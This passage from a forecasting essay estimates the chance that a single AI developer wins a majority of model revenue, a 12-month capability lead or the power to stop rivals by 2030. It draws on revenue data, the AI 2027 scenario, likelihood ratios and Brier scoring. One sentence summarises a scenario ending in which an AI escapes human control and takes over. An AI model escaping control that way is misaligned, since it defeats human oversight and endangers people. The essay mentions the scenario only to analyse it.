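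But two experts can both answer 23% and disagree about whether "rapid" could win the vote. One may be certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and the rest for "moderate", which gives "rapid" no chance of winning. Another may think there is a 23% chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. One of the survey's designers defended the method as a way to draw on the wisdom of crowds, but the institute changed its wording to describe the answers as predicted votes. The criticism doesn't affect the forecasts of valuations or test scores, which anyone can check against published figures.

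### One leading company in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might surpass humans. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The authors invented the company to avoid singling out a real one, and they assumed its lead. The low end of that range matches the usual lag between real leading developers.

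In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research, and by autumn 2027 they make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a rival three months behind would be about 13 years behind at the old pace. But the models that OpenBrain's American rivals release in July nearly match what OpenBrain had in January. Even with explosive progress, these rivals lag by about six months, half of the 12 months needed for a 12-month capability lead.

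The story has two endings, and OpenBrain doesn't dominate on its own in either. In one, its AI escapes human control and takes over. In the other, the US government shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, but it wouldn't count as a company stopping its rivals, because the government stops them.

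The forecast dates have changed more than once. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was more likely than 2027 when the story came out. In December 2025 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their estimates about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively. These revisions are about when AI will automate coding, and they provide no new evidence about how far ahead one company would be when that happens.

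*AI 2027* is most useful for showing how a small lead could matter. It can't show how likely such a lead is, because the scenario assumes one.

### Why a market for 2030 might not help

These sources give no probability for a 12-month capability lead, a majority of all model revenue or the power to stop rivals from competing. An exchange could list contracts on all three, but the prices might be misleading.

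Suppose a contract on a 12-month lead by the end of 2030 costs 10 cents, and a well-informed trader knows the true chance is 3%. The trader can bet against it by paying 90 cents for a contract that has a 97% chance of paying $1. The expected profit is 7 cents, which is less than 2% a year over four years. If a savings account pays more than that and the exchange pays no interest, the trader will not make the bet. The price could stay at 10 cents for years even if every informed trader thought it was three times too high.

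## Building the forecast and updating it

There is about a 26% chance that one developer will receive more than half of all model revenue in four consecutive quarters between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. Most of that chance comes from ordinary competition, and less than a third comes from a developer pulling away after AI takes over its research. The inputs are judgments, and halving or doubling a single one can move the total as low as 17% or as high as 45%.

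### How close the leader is to half

Anthropic now leads in revenue and, judging by the history of personal computer software, has about a 54% chance of being first at the end of 2030. But a company can be first without holding a majority, so the forecast also depends on how large Anthropic's share is today.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion. Anthropic's figure includes the cut that cloud companies keep, which doesn't count as revenue in this question. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces. It estimates that removing the cloud companies' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue figure by 20% to 40%. That estimate looks too high, because the cloud companies would have to keep 42% to 83% of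 the price of marketplace sales. If they keep 20%, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would be about $15.4 billion.

Anthropic therefore had more than half of all model revenue only if its competitors other than OpenAI earned less than $5.4 billion combined. Whether they did probably depends on Google, which doesn't publish its model revenue. Google's cloud revenue was $30.7 billion, according to myMotherLode's *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, but that includes ordinary computing and storage.

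A better clue comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said that Google's model access service was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). At that pace, Google would take in about $4.2 billion a quarter for every dollar it earns per million tokens, not counting subscriptions.

Other start-ups add less. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that 34 AI start-ups had annualised revenue of about $80 billion, and that Anthropic and OpenAI received 89% of it. The other 32 therefore earned about $2.2 billion a quarter, and some of them don't train models. If Google and all the smaller developers earned $9 billion, Anthropic's share was about 45%.

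A rougher method gives a lower figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI industry had annualised revenue of $175 billion in June. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in July was 37% of that, but the industry total includes companies that sell AI products without training models.

These shares can change quickly. OpenAI earned nearly $3 in 2025 for every dollar Anthropic earned, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Unless other developers together earned about twice as much as Anthropic, OpenAI had more than half of all model revenue that year. By the second quarter of 2026, it had 37% of the two companies' combined revenue. A question about 2025 would probably have resolved yes, but the winner would have lost its majority within months.

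### A majority through automated research

In the first path to a majority, automated research widens the gap between developers. This takes three steps, and each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- AI does most of the research at a leading developer by mid-2029 (50%).
- One developer then pulls far enough ahead for customers to notice, and stays there (30%).
- Its lead brings in more than half of all model revenue by the first quarter of 2030 (50%).

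Multiplying these gives 7.5%.

The first step needs an early date because a majority must begin by the first quarter of 2030 to last four quarters. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) offers a simple way to estimate when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo's median guess in August was that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

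log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings

or about 21 months, until May 2028. If each doubling took ten months instead, the date would be early 2030, which is too late.

Another forecaster at the project gave a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030. All these forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down. Automating research is also harder than automating coding. Clark is more optimistic, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are far less so. The 50% estimate leans towards the optimists because the Institute's panel has repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

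The second step gets only 30% because automation lengthens the lag only if the rival speeds up less than the leader did, perhaps because it has fewer chips or can't copy the leader's secret methods. Customers might also notice a three-month lead more if each month brought much larger improvements.

The evidence on the third step is mixed. Better products usually went on to win in personal computer software, but OpenAI lost its revenue lead while its models topped the Epoch index. A leader might also keep its best model private or lack the chips to serve everyone who wants it. But if the leader is Anthropic, it may need only a few more percentage points of market share.

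### A majority without a runaway

One developer could also win a majority without research speeding up, for example if its coding agent became the standard. As a starting point, the projections for 2030 imply that Anthropic would have 45% of the combined revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. If Google and everyone else together earned $200 billion, Anthropic's share of the whole market would be about 40%.

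Suppose the best guess for the largest share is 40%, and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 points. The chance that the largest share exceeds 50% would then be about 20%. It would be 11% with a standard deviation of 8 points and 31% with one of 20 points.

Recent forecasting errors have been large. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic expected its revenue to grow fourfold at most in 2026, but in nine months it earned seven times as much as in all of 2025. But Anthropic was small then, and market shares should move less as the companies grow. Recent trends also make it slightly less likely that one developer will win a majority. Econ Lab found that business spending on tokens rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October, while SpaceX gained customers faster than either.

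The calculation covers 2030 alone. The question allows any four consecutive quarters from 2027 on, which raises the chance, but requires a majority in every one of them, which lowers it. Treating these two adjustments as roughly equal leaves 20%, which applies only if the first path fails. The total is

0.075 + (1 − 0.075) × 0.20 = 0.26

| Input | Judgment | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
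| AI does most of a leader's research by mid-2029 | 50% | 23% | 32% |
| One developer pulls clearly ahead | 30% | 23% | 32% |
| Its lead brings in more than half of revenue | 50% | 23% | 32% |
| The market concentrates without a runaway | 20% | 17% | 45% |

The last input matters most, although most of the debate about dominance concerns the first three. A reliable estimate of Google's model revenue would probably improve this forecast more than another argument about how fast AI will improve itself.

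### The other questions and the earlier deadline

| One developer achieves | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all model revenue for four quarters | 13% | 26% |
| A capability lead of at least 12 months | 3% | 10% |
| The power to stop its main rivals from competing for 12 months | 0.2% | 1% |

To meet the 2028 deadline, a developer needs a majority of revenue by the first quarter of 2028, when automated research will have had little time to affect sales.

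The record gives a poor base rate for a 12-month capability lead because GPT-4 had no close rival in 2023, while today's leader has two within a few months. Counting GPT-4's near miss as half a success in three and a half years would imply about a 44% chance of a success over the next four years. The 10% forecast combines a 50% chance of automated research, a 15% chance that, if so, it makes rivals' lag long enough, and a small allowance for other causes, such as a rival that stops releasing its best models, which could give the leader an apparent 12-month lead.

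The third question gets 1% because a developer would need to gain an enormous lead and use it against its rivals, all without its government taking over.

### What to watch through 2027 and 2028

The likelihood ratios below are for the revenue question by the end of 2030. They are rough judgments.

| Observation | Source | Threshold | Direction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer stays first on capability | Epoch AI | More than 6 months without interruption | Up | 1.3 |
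| The same | Epoch AI | More than 12 months | Up | 3 |
| Open-weight models fall further behind | Epoch AI | Average lag above 8 months for a year | Up | 2 |
| The best model gets more expensive | Developers' price lists | Above $50 per million output tokens for 6 months, with no loss of revenue share | Up | 3 |
| Customers drop their second supplier | Econ Lab | Under a quarter of businesses that pay for AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI | Up | 2.5 |
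| The leader withholds models and still grows | Company announcements and accounts | No better model for 6 months, but revenue share rises by 5 points | Up | 4 |
| A law forces sharing or waiting | Text of the law | It holds back the leader more than its rivals | Down | 0.6 |
| The best model gets much cheaper | Developers' price lists | The leader's best model falls below $20 | Down | 0.6 |
| An open-weight model takes first place | Epoch AI | At least 91 days in one year | Down | 0.2 |
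| No developer comes close to half | Audited accounts and independent estimates | Largest share below 35% in every quarter of 2028 | Down | 0.2 |

Six months in first place is weak evidence of future dominance, because OpenAI has held first place that long twice since GPT-4 lost the lead and still lost its revenue lead. Anthropic's run in first place since June may have ended. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes in which company leads since March 2023, three more than the September table contains. Recalculated scores could explain the difference.

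The lag of open-weight models has grown slightly, from three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate to four months since January 2026. A few well-timed releases could reverse that increase, so the threshold is set high, at eight months.

A higher price alone wouldn't show market power, because a larger model also costs more to run, so the threshold requires the leader to raise its price without losing share. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, according to FutureSearch, while four generations of its Opus models cost $25. But Opus 5.5 costs $20, and Jin reports that OpenAI has cut prices to win customers. FutureSearch's median forecast for Anthropic's top price in May 2027 is $40. That forecast deserves some weight, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best AI forecasters are only slightly worse than the best human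 professionals.

Customers aren't dropping their second suppliers yet. In Ramp's data, half of the businesses that pay for AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the large companies Andreessen Horowitz surveyed, 81% used three or more model families, up from 68%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

A leader that stopped releasing better models and still gained share would be the strongest sign of dominance in the table. At present, a developer that waits six months can expect at least one rival to pass it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September but released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months, so that delay was too short to count.

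A law is harder to treat as evidence because it changes the chance of dominance directly, and legislators might pass it because one developer was pulling ahead. For a major law, it is better to recalculate the inputs. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments enforced such a delay, the first path would contribute almost nothing, and the total would fall to about 20%. Slowing down already has some support inside the industry. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's view that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress.

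No open-weight model has ever led a broad index outright, according to FutureSearch. If one held first place for three months, that would be strong evidence against dominance, because anyone could then sell the best model. It wouldn't be conclusive, since customers might still prefer one company's service. Dominance would be ruled out if no company had more than half of model revenue in the first quarter of 2030, because four consecutive quarters would no longer fit before the deadline.

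### One update, step by step

Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic raises the price of its best model above $50 and loses no revenue share over the next six months. A forecaster might expect this in 45% of futures in which one developer gets a majority and in 15% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.

A probability of 26% corresponds to odds of 26 to 74. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 78 to 74, or about 51%. The same multiplication would move a more sceptical forecaster from 17% to about 38%. The two forecasters would still disagree, even though they saw the same evidence and interpreted it the same way.

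If the price rise hasn't happened by the end of 2028, that is evidence too. The ratio for not seeing it is

(1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.65

which lowers 26% to about 19%. Forecasters who update on striking news but ignore its absence will drift towards believing in dominance.

### What the chance of winning is worth

An investor may want to know how much of Anthropic's value comes from its chance of dominating. If Anthropic has a 54% chance of still being first in 2030, and a 30% chance of holding a majority if it is first, its chance of dominating is about 16%. That leaves 10 percentage points of the overall chance that one developer dominates for OpenAI, Google and everyone else.

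In the earlier $1 trillion market, a winner with half the revenue would gain about $500 billion over second place, in today's money, if it led from 2030 to 2034. The expected value for Anthropic is

0.16 × $500 billion = $80 billion

or about 5% of the $1.5 trillion at which it went public. An investor can therefore think dominance unlikely and still buy the shares, because nearly all of the price has to come from being a successful developer among several.

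Even the $80 billion estimate may be too high, because it assumes a five-year lead, while the question requires only four quarters. A lead that lasted only through 2030 would be worth about $120 billion, which would put the expected value of Anthropic's chance at $19 billion. The estimate also assumes the winner has a 40% operating margin, but Anthropic's adjusted margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS. At that margin, a five-year lead would gain Anthropic only about $85 billion, for an expected value of $14 billion.

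A $500 billion gain also makes racing harder to justify. To break even, the $124 billion of extra spending in the earlier example would have to raise a developer's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is almost as large as the current chance that any developer wins at all.

### Common errors

Mixing measures is easy to spot because the evidence and the claim are about different quantities. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic first in business spending on models with 32%, ahead of OpenAI with 25%, according to BigDATAwire. But OpenAI earned almost three times as much total revenue as Anthropic that year, so anyone using Menlo's figures to forecast total revenue would have picked the wrong leader.

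Counting one fact twice is harder to notice. If Anthropic raised its prices and its customers also dropped OpenAI, multiplying the two ratios in the table would raise the forecast from 26% to 72%. But one reason a price rise can succeed is that customers have no second supplier. If, once the price rise is known, the second observation is only 1.3 times as likely with dominance as without it, the forecast should be 58%.

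Forecasters can do this with their own opinions too. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three methods of predicting automated coding gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Waiting about three months before treating a new leader as unusual is safer than raising the forecast on release day, because rivals usually catch up in that time. Google held first place with Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days, so a forecaster who mistook that launch for a lasting lead would have raised their forecast and then lowered it a few weeks later.

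Multiplying the probabilities of steps as if they were independent usually gives too low a number. In the first path above, the 30% chance of a clear lead assumes automated research. If the chance without it is only 4%, the overall chance of a clear lead is 17%. A forecaster who multiplied by 17% instead of 30% would get about 4% for the whole path instead of 7.5%.

Interested parties tend to publish numbers that favour them. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture capital investor in OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's revenue lead and said that tokens were a better measure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). He also said that OpenAI is gaining share of tokens because it charges less for them. Khosla may be right that low prices will pay off by 2030, but a forecaster who adopted his measure would no longer be forecasting revenue.

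Even when a source is biased, its trend is often more reliable than its level. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, 4 times as fast. They probably overestimate the effect, but the AI Futures Project points out that a constant bias wouldn't create such a steep increase.

### Scoring the forecast

Before the question opens, the forecaster should save its exact wording, the date, the probability and the reasons for each input. The wording can be as precise as that of *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open that specifies the leaderboard, the column, the hour and two rules for breaking ties.

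The 26% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.07 if no developer gets a majority by the end of 2030, and 0.55 if one does. A 5% forecast would score 0.003 or 0.90. A "no" would therefore barely separate the two forecasts, and a "yes" would favor the 26% forecast but could be luck.

Smaller questions give an earlier and fairer test. Here are three that could open now:

- Will one developer be first on the Epoch index without interruption throughout 2027? (8%)
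- Will at least half of the businesses that pay for AI in Ramp's December 2027 data pay both Anthropic and OpenAI? (55%)
- Will any developer have more than half of model revenue in the first quarter of 2027? (25%)

With twenty or more such questions, a forecaster can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time.

The forecaster should record a new probability every quarter and average their Brier scores once the answer is known. Scoring only the last probability would reward somebody who was wrong for three years and corrected the mistake in the final week. FutureSearch keeps this kind of record for its Anthropic forecasts and dates every revision. It gave an 89% chance that Anthropic would go public at a value above $1 trillion by March 2027, and that forecast received a Brier score of 0.01 when this happened in November.

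The forecast's reasons need checking as well as the total. If Anthropic gets its majority in 2027 because its coding agent outsells everyone else's, the forecast will have been right about concentration, but that result won't support the 7.5% assigned to automated research.
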